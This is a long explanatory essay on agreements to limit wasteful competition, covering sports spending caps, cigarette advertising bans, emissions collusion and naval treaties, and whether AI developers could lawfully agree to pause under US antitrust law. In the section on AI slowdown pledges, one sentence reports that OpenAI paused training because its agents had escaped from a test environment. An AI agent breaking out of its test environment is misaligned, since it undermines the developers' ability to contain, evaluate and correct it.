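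The National Basketball Association (NBA) used to rely on a similar tax, but its 2023 labour agreement added non-financial penalties. A team whose payroll passes a second, higher threshold loses some of its freedom to trade and sign players and some control over a future draft pick. The Boston Celtics won the title in 2024 and traded away two important players in the summer of 2025, largely to get below that threshold. These restrictions seem to matter more to a rich owner than the tax does.

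Caps clearly affect pay. The National Hockey League cancelled its whole 2004–05 season in a dispute with its players, who then accepted a cap and a 24% cut in their existing salaries. The league had commissioned a report that put players' costs at 75% of revenue, a figure the union disputed. Under the new agreement, they started at 54%. This saved very little in resources, since the same players played the same game. Most of the money moved from employees to owners, as it would with a limit on bidding for AI researchers.

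The effect on competition is less obvious. New England won six NFL titles between 2002 and 2019 under a hard cap, because equal payrolls don't equalise coaching or luck with a quarterback. A different team won the NBA title each year from 2019 to 2025, but most of those titles came before the new penalties. It is also unclear whether fans want closer contests. Petróczy and Csató review Formula 1 research which found that online interest in the championship falls by a third once its outcome is certain, but that American television audiences may prefer races with a clear favourite.

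### Limits tied to revenue

European football has mostly limited clubs' spending relative to their income. From 2011 the European governing body, UEFA, required clubs in its competitions to roughly break even. Since the 2025–26 season it has limited spending on wages, transfers and agents to 70% of a club's revenue. England's Premier League let most clubs lose up to £105 million over three years, then changed to a spending limit of 85% of revenue for 2026–27.

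Limiting each club's spending to a share of its revenue preserves the order of the clubs. At 70%, a club with revenue of £700 million can spend £490 million, and one with £200 million can spend £140 million, even if its owner is willing to pay for more. This is close to the freeze at existing positions that favoured the leader in the all-pay auction. In November 2025 the Premier League's clubs voted down an additional common ceiling, tied to the television income of the lowest-earning club. It would have restrained the richest clubs first.

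Europe's top-division clubs went from a combined loss of about €1.7 billion in 2011 to a profit of about €600 million in 2017, by UEFA's figures. Broadcasting income was growing fast, so the break-even rule does not account for all of the improvement. The economists Thomas Peeters and Stefan Szymanski simulated the rule in 2014 and estimated that it could lower the ratio of wages to revenue in England's top division by up to 15%. They concluded that it would mainly raise profits and do little to improve competitive balance.

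English football has punished clubs severely when their accounts clearly showed a breach. Everton exceeded the permitted loss by £19.5 million and lost ten points in November 2023, reduced to six on appeal. Everton lost two more points the following April for a second breach. Nottingham Forest exceeded its limit by £34.5 million and lost four points. Both clubs had filed accounts that showed the losses, so the hearings were mostly about excuses and the size of the penalty.

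The case against Manchester City is about whether the club reported its finances accurately. In September 2026 the Premier League announced that an independent commission had found City guilty of serious financial breaches over nine seasons, from 2009–10 to 2017–18. The commission found that sponsors had paid only part of what their contracts stated, while the club's owner secretly supplied the rest. Other sham arrangements moved costs out of the club's books. Together, these schemes improved City's reported finances by more than £900 million. City won the league three times in those nine seasons.

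Clubs can gain from this kind of deception when a spending limit depends on their income. Under a limit on losses, each pound of invented sponsorship lets a club spend another pound. Under a limit of 70% of income, it lets the club spend another 70p. Under a fixed ceiling like Formula 1's, inventing income would gain a team nothing, and a team would have to hide spending to cheat.

The Premier League began investigating Manchester City in December 2018, after a magazine published leaked emails, and brought charges in February 2023. An independent commission found that City had tried to obstruct the investigation. UEFA had imposed its own ban in 2020, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned it, partly because some allegations were too old under UEFA's rules. City denies wrongdoing and has appealed. When the Premier League published the *Independent Commission's full decision on Manchester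 City* (2026) on 6 December, an appeal board was expected to rule in the new year. The commission will consider the penalty separately. Any points deduction will come at least eight years after the last of the seasons in question and will affect a largely different group of players.

### Caps in American college sport

A cap without a secure legal basis can be overturned in court, as one was in college sport. In the early 1990s the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most college sport, limited the pay of one category of junior basketball coach to $16,000 a year. Some of these coaches had earned several times as much. They sued, and in *Law v. NCAA* (1998) a federal appeals court held the limit unlawful. The NCAA had argued that the limit saved money and kept competition even. The court did not accept that lower costs alone benefited competition, and it saw no proof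 that the limit made contests more equal. A college could, after all, spend the savings on recruiting players. The NCAA later agreed to pay the coaches about $54.5 million.

The NCAA resisted paying athletes for decades but gave way after a series of lawsuits. In June 2025 a federal judge approved the settlement of *House v. NCAA*, which provides about $2.8 billion for former athletes and lets colleges pay current ones directly, up to a cap of $20.5 million per college in 2025–26. The biggest conferences set up the College Sports Commission to enforce the cap.

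Payments by outsiders don't count towards this cap, and groups of wealthy supporters were already paying players through supposed endorsement deals. Athletes must therefore report any outside deal worth $600 or more. The commission checks whether deals with a college's supporters have a real business purpose and a plausible price. Judging a deal is harder than adding up a payroll, because it is hard to know what a quarterback's endorsement of a local car dealer is worth.

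The commission also had to ask colleges to accept its authority. In November 2025 it sent them an agreement giving up their right to sue over its decisions, and Texas's attorney general urged the state's universities not to sign. College athletes have no union that could agree to the cap on their behalf, and future athletes may challenge it.

### Why teams put up with the limits

A league's strongest means of enforcement is its control over who competes. A Formula 1 team accepts the cost cap by entering the championship, and if it doesn't pay a fine on time, it automatically loses the right to race until it pays. No other series would bring it comparable income. But a league has much less power over many teams acting together than over one. In 2009, teams defeated the first cap by threatening to break away. A limit therefore needs the consent of most of the strong teams, and they will shape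 it to suit themselves.

Teams also have a reason to want their rivals to survive, because they sell games, which no team can produce alone. The league sells broadcasting rights for all of them and shares out the money. In the contest model, $k$ was positive for rivals who wanted to beat each other, and shared revenue works like a negative $k$. The hockey players who wanted a helmet rule were in the same league and would meet again the next week, whereas most companies would be happy to see a competitor close.

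Access to a team's accounts is less useful if the league can't also inspect the other companies involved. The Premier League could demand Manchester City's books but not its sponsors', and City had also deceived its own auditors. The FIA can investigate a team's whole corporate group but might still miss a favour from an unrelated company. Wind-tunnel runs are easier to check than costs because each team may use only one nominated tunnel, and the FIA only has to establish whether a run took place.

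A penalty also has to take away something the team wants more than money. Points, draft picks and testing time all affect rank, which the team overspent to improve. These penalties work best when they come quickly, as Everton's did, but any penalty for Manchester City will come late. They also depend on the league itself awarding the prize. A league can take a title away from a team that cheated, but if the prize were sales, it could not make customers return a product they preferred.

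Salary caps in American professional leagues hold up in court because the players have agreed to them. US law largely shields limits that employers negotiate with a union from antitrust claims, and players have used this to win concessions, including a guaranteed share of revenue and minimum payrolls. The NCAA had no such agreement with junior coaches, and its limit on their pay did not survive in court.

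## What happened when manufacturers, advertisers and navies agreed to compete less

Cigarette companies, carmakers and navies have no equivalent of a sports league, which can dock points from cheats or bar them from racing, so their agreements have relied on a law, a trade association or the fear that rivals would retaliate. Some of these agreements saved money, others mostly moved the spending elsewhere, and two probably made the air dirtier.

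### Cigarettes leave television

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the nine American cigarette manufacturers were ready to stop advertising on television and radio. Time's *Tobacco* reported that they wanted protection from antitrust law, because broadcasters stood to lose about $225 million a year and might sue them for colluding. Congress then banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. Manufacturers had little chance to cheat, because the government licensed every broadcaster and anyone with a television could spot a breach.

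Cigarette companies had reasons to welcome a ban on broadcast advertising. They spent 61% of their marketing budget on broadcasting in 1970, and much of that probably went to winning smokers from one another. Gallet found in *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior In The Cigarette Industry* (1999) that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban. The end of cigarette advertisements also allowed the networks to drop the antismoking commercials they had been required to run since 1967.

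The companies reported the following spending on advertising, in millions of dollars.

| | 1970 | 1971 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | 217 | 2 | 0 |
| Newspapers and magazines | 64 | 158 | 195 |
| Billboards and public transport | 12 | 61 | 71 |
| Other | 21 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 315 | 252 | 307 |

In the first year of the broadcast advertising ban, cigarette companies cut their spending on broadcasting by $215 million but spent $152 million more on other marketing, so they saved only about 30 cents of each dollar cut. Robert Walker, the chairman of American Brands, had predicted that "the battleground for cigarette sales will probably switch to other media".

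Even that saving didn't last, as Qi (2011) points out in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, and spending passed its old level within five years. On a wider measure that includes promotions such as free samples, spending rose from $361 million in 1970 to $491 million in 1975. Consumer prices rose by about 39% over the same period, so in real terms spending had only just returned to its 1970 level. It went well past that level in 1976, reaching $639 million. The published version, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, attributes 74% of the rebound to the way competition in the industry developed over time and 26% to learning, presumably about how to use the media that remained.

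Economists disagree about whether cigarette companies benefited from the 1971 ban on broadcast advertising. In *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009) compared the industry's costs with the minimum needed to sell the same number of cigarettes. Average inefficiency fell by about 48% after the ban, and they concluded that the industry as a whole had never needed broadcast advertising. Their method treats sales after 1971 as evidence that the companies could have managed without television earlier. But by then television had already made their brands famous, and they faced fewer antismoking commercials.

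Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that profits rose and competition weakened after the ban. An earlier study of share prices also found that the companies gained, but Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation*, got conflicting results. Wooster and Gallet (2005) estimate that antismoking policies between 1964 and 1971 cost the industry about $1.5 billion, but that total covers 23 regulatory events, so it provides little evidence about the ban alone.

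The companies' ranking still changed after the ban. Philip Morris's market share rose from 16.8% in 1970 to 35.8% in 1985, according to *The Role of Retail Prices and Promotions in Determining Cigarette Brand Market Shares* (Tauras, Peck and Chaloupka, 2006). It overtook R. J. Reynolds, which stayed at about 32%, while American Tobacco fell from 19.3% to 7.4%. Philip Morris had been gaining and American Tobacco losing since the 1950s, so the ban may not have contributed to these changes.

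The ban may have made it harder for newcomers to enter the cigarette market. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (Holak and Reddy, 1986) found that smokers switched brands less after it, and according to a Mother Jones timeline, Cullman realised in 1969 that launching a new brand without television would be prohibitively expensive. Six companies held over 99% of the market until the early 1990s, but they had also held over 99% in 1955, when they could all advertise on television, so other barriers must already have been keeping rivals out. *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry* (Mirza, 2019) compared 64 countries and found that advertising bans raised market concentration by about 13% on average. The effect came from developing countries, and limited bans, which the American one resembles, made little or no difference.

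Newspapers and magazines benefited most clearly, since their cigarette advertising revenue more than doubled in a year. Public health gained less than the ban's supporters had hoped. Sales per adult fell by 5% between 1967 and 1970, while the antismoking commercials were running, then rose by almost 4% by 1973 before declining again. Doron argued in a 1979 article, now in the Cato Institute's online archive, that the ban had suited the industry for this reason. Other things also changed in those years, but an agreement that stops both sides from advertising can help the side that was losing the argument.

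### When the outsiders don't sign

The television ban bound every cigarette company, including any that might enter later, while a second agreement, in 1998, bound only the companies that signed it. The four biggest, with nearly 97% of American sales, signed to settle lawsuits brought by the states. They gave up most billboards and sponsorship, among other things, and promised the states large annual payments.

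Competition moved to price. Tauras and colleagues calculate that marketing spending per pack, adjusted for inflation, slightly more than tripled from 1995 to 2003. Price-related promotions made up nearly 95% of the 2003 total, and most of the money went on discounts. A discount wastes less than an advertising campaign, because the smoker keeps the money, but it also makes smoking cheaper.

The settlement also gave an opening to companies that hadn't signed. They were supposed to pay similar sums into escrow accounts so that they couldn't undercut the signatories, but each state had to refund any amount above its own share of the national settlement. A small company that sold all its cigarettes in one state with a 5% share could get back 95% of its payments. The five established companies' share of the market fell from 98% in 1997 to 86% in 2003, and most states didn't close the loophole until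 2004. Escaping the payments probably helped the newcomers more than the limits on advertising did, but four companies that controlled almost the whole market still lost a noticeable part of it to outsiders within five years.

### Japan's 280-horsepower limit

For about fifteen years from 1989, Japanese carmakers advertised no car in Japan with more than 280 metric horsepower (about 276 by the American measure), though no law set this limit. Their trade association had reached an informal understanding with the Ministry of Transport, which was worried about road deaths.

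In practice, the limit applied only to advertised horsepower. Engineers kept improving acceleration, grip and handling, and when enthusiasts tested cars such as the Nissan Skyline GT-R, they often measured well over 280 horsepower. Exports were exempt. Toyota sold its Supra with 320 horsepower in the United States and an official 280 in Japan, so it had to develop the more powerful engine anyway. The carmakers can't have saved much beyond what they would have spent competing over advertised horsepower.

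European carmakers had never joined the agreement, and by the early 2000s they were selling more powerful luxury cars in Japan. Road deaths had fallen from over 11,000 in 1992 to under 8,000 in 2003, but the limit hadn't changed in that time and probably had little to do with the fall. In 2004 the association dropped the limit with the ministry's consent, and Honda brought out a 300-horsepower Legend the same year. Companies had little reason to break the agreement openly, because it stopped so little of what they wanted to do. Its long life is therefore weak evidence that an informal limit would hold if it restricted companies more.

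### The race to trade first

On a modern stock exchange, a trader can win by being a few millionths of a second faster than everyone else. Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when the price of a related asset jumps, so that the shares are now worth £10.02. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer while other traders send messages to accept it, and the exchange processes them in the order they arrive. Whoever is first gains £20, or avoids losing it in the dealer's case, and coming second earns nothing. The firms therefore pay for faster cables, radio links and chips, but each improvement helps a firm only until its rivals match it.

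In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured how much money is at stake when traders race to trade first. Ordinary market data leave out the traders who arrived too late, so they obtained the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including the failed ones, for 43 trading days in 2015. For a typical share in the FTSE 100 index, they found about one race a minute, with the winner often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up roughly a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Extending the result to share markets worldwide, they estimated that the races are worth about $5 billion a year.

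That $5 billion is an estimate of the prize. The firms' spending on speed is harder to observe, though over time it shouldn't exceed what they expect to win. Dealers who expect to lose some of these races charge ordinary investors more for trading. The study estimates that ending the races would cut the market's cost of providing that service by 17%.

An earlier paper by Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim may have the clearest evidence of investments that cancel out. It examines brief price gaps between two American products that track the same share index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths by 2011. Traders had become more than ten times faster, but the profit from each gap had hardly changed.

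Budish and his co-authors want exchanges to collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. An advantage of one millionth of a second would then matter only if the news arrived in the last millionth of a second of the period, about one time in 100,000. If several traders wanted the dealer's outdated offer, their orders would all arrive in time and they would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards £10.02 and leave the dealer almost unharmed. The proposal doesn't limit what traders spend, so nobody has to inspect their accounts, and a trader who goes on buying faster equipment wastes money.

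Exchanges have been slow to adopt batch trading, probably because they sell fast connections and data to firms that compete on speed. An exchange that switched alone might also lose business to the others. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had traded in batches for decades, introduced continuous trading in 2020.

The proposal does the public so little harm because hardly anyone outside the race cares whether a trade takes place a tenth of a second later. AI developers' customers do care how good the models are, so they would lose out under a rule that removed the reward for having the better model. A closer equivalent would remove only the reward for being slightly earlier, for example by having an evaluator approve new models on fixed dates a few times a year.

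### Agreeing not to clean up

In January 1969 the US Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on pollution-control devices without charge, so that each could use the others' inventions. According to the government, they had also agreed that none would fit a device before the others were ready. Under those terms, a company that invented a better device could not charge its rivals for it or attract customers by having it first, so it had little reason to invent one.

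California unintentionally showed that the carmakers could move faster than they claimed. In 1964 they told the state that they couldn't fit exhaust controls until the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices made by outside firms, and this approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. By August the carmakers said they could meet the earlier date with their own devices.

The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The companies admitted nothing but promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls and to license their existing patents freely. Because there was no trial, nobody established how much smog the arrangement had caused in the more than ten years it lasted. The public had no way of knowing what pollution controls real competition would have produced.

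German carmakers made a similar agreement. New diesel cars can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. The European Commission concluded in 2021 that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had assured one another that none of them would. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

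Cigarette companies had once done something comparable at a regulator's request. In 1960 the Federal Trade Commission got them to stop advertising tar and nicotine levels, so a company with a lower-tar cigarette could no longer say so. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* found that tobacco shares rose in response and that large companies did better out of it than small ones. The regulator later changed its mind. Cigarettes with 15 milligrams of tar or less had 2% of the market in 1967 and 56% in 1981, by which time the companies were devoting most of their marketing to them. (Smokers who switched may not have been much safer, since people tend to inhale low-tar cigarettes more deeply.)

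In all three cases, the rivals limited the one kind of competition that might have benefited outsiders. AI developers would do the same if they agreed not to test any model more thoroughly than the law requires. They could present such an agreement as a common safety standard, much as the American carmakers presented theirs as a patent-sharing agreement.

### Five navies and their battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships.

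| | Tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no signatory could start one for ten years. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. No court or higher authority enforced the agreement, so a country that cheated risked only that the others would start building again.

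Japan had wanted 70% of the American limit. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%, so the American delegates held out. Japan accepted 60% in exchange for a promise that the United States and Britain would not strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the combination of fewer battleships and weaker bases as an attempt to make attack harder for everyone in the Pacific, and the ratio as an example of states using arms control to gain an advantage. Both descriptions seem right, and the second helps to explain why many Japanese naval officers resented the treaty from the start.

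American naval spending fell by about half, from about $650 million in 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, and stayed near that level for several years. Some of the fall was ordinary demobilisation, and Congress might have refused to pay for the planned ships anyway. But it's hard to believe Congress would have cut so far if Britain and Japan had kept building.

Much of the rivalry moved to cruisers, smaller warships that the treaty limited to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit in number. All five navies were soon building cruisers of about the maximum size, though few of them had wanted ships that size before the treaty. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit on numbers. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, allowed the United States 18 of the most heavily armed cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, but France and Italy did not accept these limits.

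Some of the money went into aircraft carriers, which turned out to matter more than battleships. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished hulls into carriers, as the treaty permitted. Japan's two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. In *Economics of the Arms Race* (1983), Christopher Green compares an arms race to a tub of water, where spending is the flow from the tap, the number of weapons is the water level, and their quality is the temperature. The Washington treaty reduced the number of weapons, but the navies could still improve their quality.

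Signatories also cheated, mostly on weight. Nobody could secretly build an extra battleship, because construction took years in shipyards that any attaché could watch, but navies had no way to weigh each other's cruisers. Italy's *Zara* class exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by well over a thousand tons, and Japan declared its *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons when the ships were considerably heavier. Cheating gave these countries somewhat better ships but did not change the ranking of the navies.

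Japan left the treaty legally. After the other powers refused it equality, it gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then built the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old maximum. The notice gave Japan's rivals more time to prepare than secret defection would have, though they used it slowly.

### What lasts, and who pays for it

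Green argues that arms agreements behave like cartels and collapse without legal enforcement. Cigarette prices fit his account. In the 1920s the leading companies kept prices high by following one another's increases, until small firms began selling packs for ten cents. By 1932 these cheap brands had about a quarter of the market, and the leaders had to cut their own prices. But the battleship limits held for almost fifteen years without legal enforcement. No outsider could disrupt the agreement as the ten-cent brands had, because no other country could build a comparable battle fleet within a few years. Each signatory could also see what the others were building in time to respond.

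Price cartels are hard to sustain because each member can win customers by secretly offering a discount. The emissions agreements didn't have this problem, since drivers couldn't easily compare exhaust fumes and a carmaker that broke ranks would have won few customers. That made restraint easy to sustain, but it also made it harmful. How long an agreement lasts is therefore no guide to whether it serves the public. A more useful question is who would have wanted what the rivals stopped providing. Few people outside the navies and shipyards missed the battleships, but city-dwellers would have wanted cleaner exhausts, and they weren't represented at the carmakers' meetings.

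The record of these cases is also skewed, because historians pay more attention to treaties that governments signed than to races in which nobody ever proposed a limit. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) is an attempt to correct for this. It compares the American and Soviet nuclear race, which had decades of negotiation, with the nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, which had none. The difference seemed to come from whether the rivals connected the arms race to the rest of their relations, rather than from how they measured their forces or how well they could spy on each other. Two cases can't establish much, but the Washington conference fits the pattern, since the same governments also signed agreements there about China and the Pacific islands.

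The bias is in the opposite direction for secret agreements, because economists mostly know about cartels that a member betrayed or an investigator caught, and those may be less stable than the ones that stayed hidden. The AdBlue agreement might have gone unnoticed if Daimler had kept quiet, and nobody knows how many other agreements were never discovered.

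## Whether AI companies may lawfully agree to slow down

Unlike the carmakers who agreed in private to hold back cleaner exhausts, AI developers have discussed slowing down in essays, open letters and social media posts that their customers' lawyers can read. They have promised little so far. If they promised more, they might break American antitrust law, which is harshest when competitors agree to hold back products.

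### The calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, called on all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that no lab could be confident the others would also pause.

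At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, both said they would prefer AI to advance more slowly. Neither offered to slow his own company. Hassabis said a slowdown would take coordination, and Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with foreign rivals.

In a June essay on AI that designs its own successors, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Nobody had written such rules, so this conditional offer didn't yet oblige Anthropic to do anything.

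The "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed in July. Its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and within nine hours the heads of three rival labs had endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

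The firmest promise was to allow outside inspection. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the same access as an employee, whatever its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). None of the four men named a speed, a budget or a release date.

Any resulting change in pace is hard to find. Fortune reported later that month that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, but this was because its agents had again escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's computing commitments seem to have kept growing. The government affected releases more than the companies' own appeals did. That summer, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

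### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban ordinary business contracts, which all restrain somebody, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff must first show that there was an agreement. Companies that slow down separately haven't made one, even if each is watching the others. But the distinction can be hard to draw. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to human-level AI first. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) argues that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but would need the other company's consent to assist it. Carrying out the promise could therefore create an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

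If there was an agreement, the court applies one of two tests. It condemns a few kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se", so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. It judges most others under the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition. The companies can respond with benefits such as a better product, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

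A joint pause resembles a limit on output, which courts usually treat as automatically illegal. The Supreme Court stated that rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) but made an exception for the plan at issue, which limited how many college football games television could show. Because college football can't exist unless the colleges agree on some rules, the Court examined the plan's effects before striking it down. AI developers would struggle to use the same exception, since each can make and sell a model without its rivals' help.

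Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was harmful in its own case.

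That ruling doesn't forbid all joint work on safety. If developers agree on a common test and publish the results, customers can compare models more easily, which helps competition. An agreement not to release models before a certain date has no such effect. The pacing Altman describes is somewhere between these two. He wrote that progress should be slower than it could be because safety measures "have significant costs". A delay that results from testing is easier to defend than one the companies agree on for its own sake.

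Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who were never the companies' customers. No company's lawyer could promise that leniency, and a company that wrongly counted on it would face years of litigation.

### Why a pause that works is easier to attack

In the most developed proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. All of them resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Each part of the scheme that makes it more reliable also gives a plaintiff better evidence against the developers.

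| What holds the pause together | What a plaintiff could use it to show |
|---|---|
| A written commitment | The companies made an agreement |
| Notice when a model fails | Rivals discussed unreleased products |
| Inspections | Each company relied on the others to hold back |
| Penalties for defection | No company was free to compete |

The legal risk is lowest if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and highest if all of them sign a contract. Alaga and Schuett also describe an arrangement in which each developer signs separately with the same auditor. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. Companies that use an intermediary can also still be sued. Judge McKee, writing for a federal appeals court, revived a case in which hotel guests accuse Atlantic City casinos of fixing room prices through a shared software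 supplier.

Developers in an assurance game may need little formal agreement. It might be enough for evaluators to publish their findings and for each company to decide independently whether to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers need a way to punish cheating, but a written agreement on penalties would be among the most damaging evidence a company could have to produce in court. The law is therefore the greatest obstacle in the cases where developers most need a formal agreement.

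### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the September endorsements, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

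The complaint dates most of the coordination to 12 September but traces its beginnings to the July statement, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Endorsing an essay is not obviously a promise to do anything, which is a problem for the plaintiffs. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a complaint has needed facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. His remark may help the plaintiffs more than the posts do, although the companies could have discussed safety for weeks without agreeing on a pace.

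Harm would also be hard to prove if plaintiffs could not identify a model that the alleged agreement delayed. But the damages could be large. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that slower progress took 5% off the value of their subscriptions for a year. They have lost $12 each, or $120 million in total. Antitrust law triples that to $360 million, and the plaintiffs can collect the whole amount from any one of the companies.

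The four companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Before the suit, Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman had said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge dismissed the antitrust claim in a separate case brought by ChatGPT users. That case was about Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's cloud computing, so the dismissal gives little indication of how a court will rule in this one.

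### Can a court weigh the harm that competition does?

Some scholars think antitrust law relies too heavily on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Maurice Stucke, in *Is Competition Always Good?* (2013), gives as an exception races for relative advantage, such as when hockey players go without helmets to gain an edge. Peter Hammer argued in *Antitrust Beyond Competition* (2000) that courts should sometimes allow a restraint that corrects a market failure, if it leaves society better off overall. On that view, developers could defend a pause by showing that it prevented more harm than it caused.

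The closest American case concerned student aid. For decades, officials from the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) met each year to agree on how much a family should pay if its child was admitted to more than one of them. They also agreed to give aid only to students who needed it. They argued that without these agreements they would bid for the best students with money meant for poor ones. Robert Frank has defended such agreements among colleges as limits on a positional arms race. The Justice Department sued in 1991, and MIT lost at trial, but in 1993 an appeals court ordered the trial judge to give more weight to the agreements' social benefits. The parties then settled.

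Congress later exempted colleges that ignored applicants' finances in admissions. The exemption lasted until 2022. That year, former students sued a group of universities that had relied on it, alleging that some had favoured rich applicants and so never qualified. A dozen of them agreed to pay about $320 million in total without admitting wrongdoing. Congress can therefore exempt a specific agreement and attach a condition to it, but a breach of that condition can go unchallenged for a long time.

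European law allows more of this kind of weighing. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but companies can defend one if it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to let manufacturers jointly stop making the least efficient washing machines. It counted the reduction in pollution as well as the savings on electricity bills. Under its current guidelines, benefits to society count only if the product's buyers are a substantial part of the group that benefits. An AI catastrophe would presumably hurt users along with everyone else, so developers could try this defence. They would need evidence of how much danger the pause removed. Companies that agree to hold back without such a case risk fines like those over AdBlue tanks.

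### Acting alone, asking first, or changing the law

The legally safest course for a developer is to act alone, as Anthropic did when it invited evaluators in. This works for measures that require little sacrifice, but Anthropic wrote that pausing alone would only change which developer is ahead.

Developers can also ask the antitrust agencies which agreements they would tolerate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and are now writing new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The new guidelines could describe a pause that the agencies would judge under the rule of reason. A company with a specific plan can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would be likely to sue. Neither the guidelines nor a letter would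 bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so neither would have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

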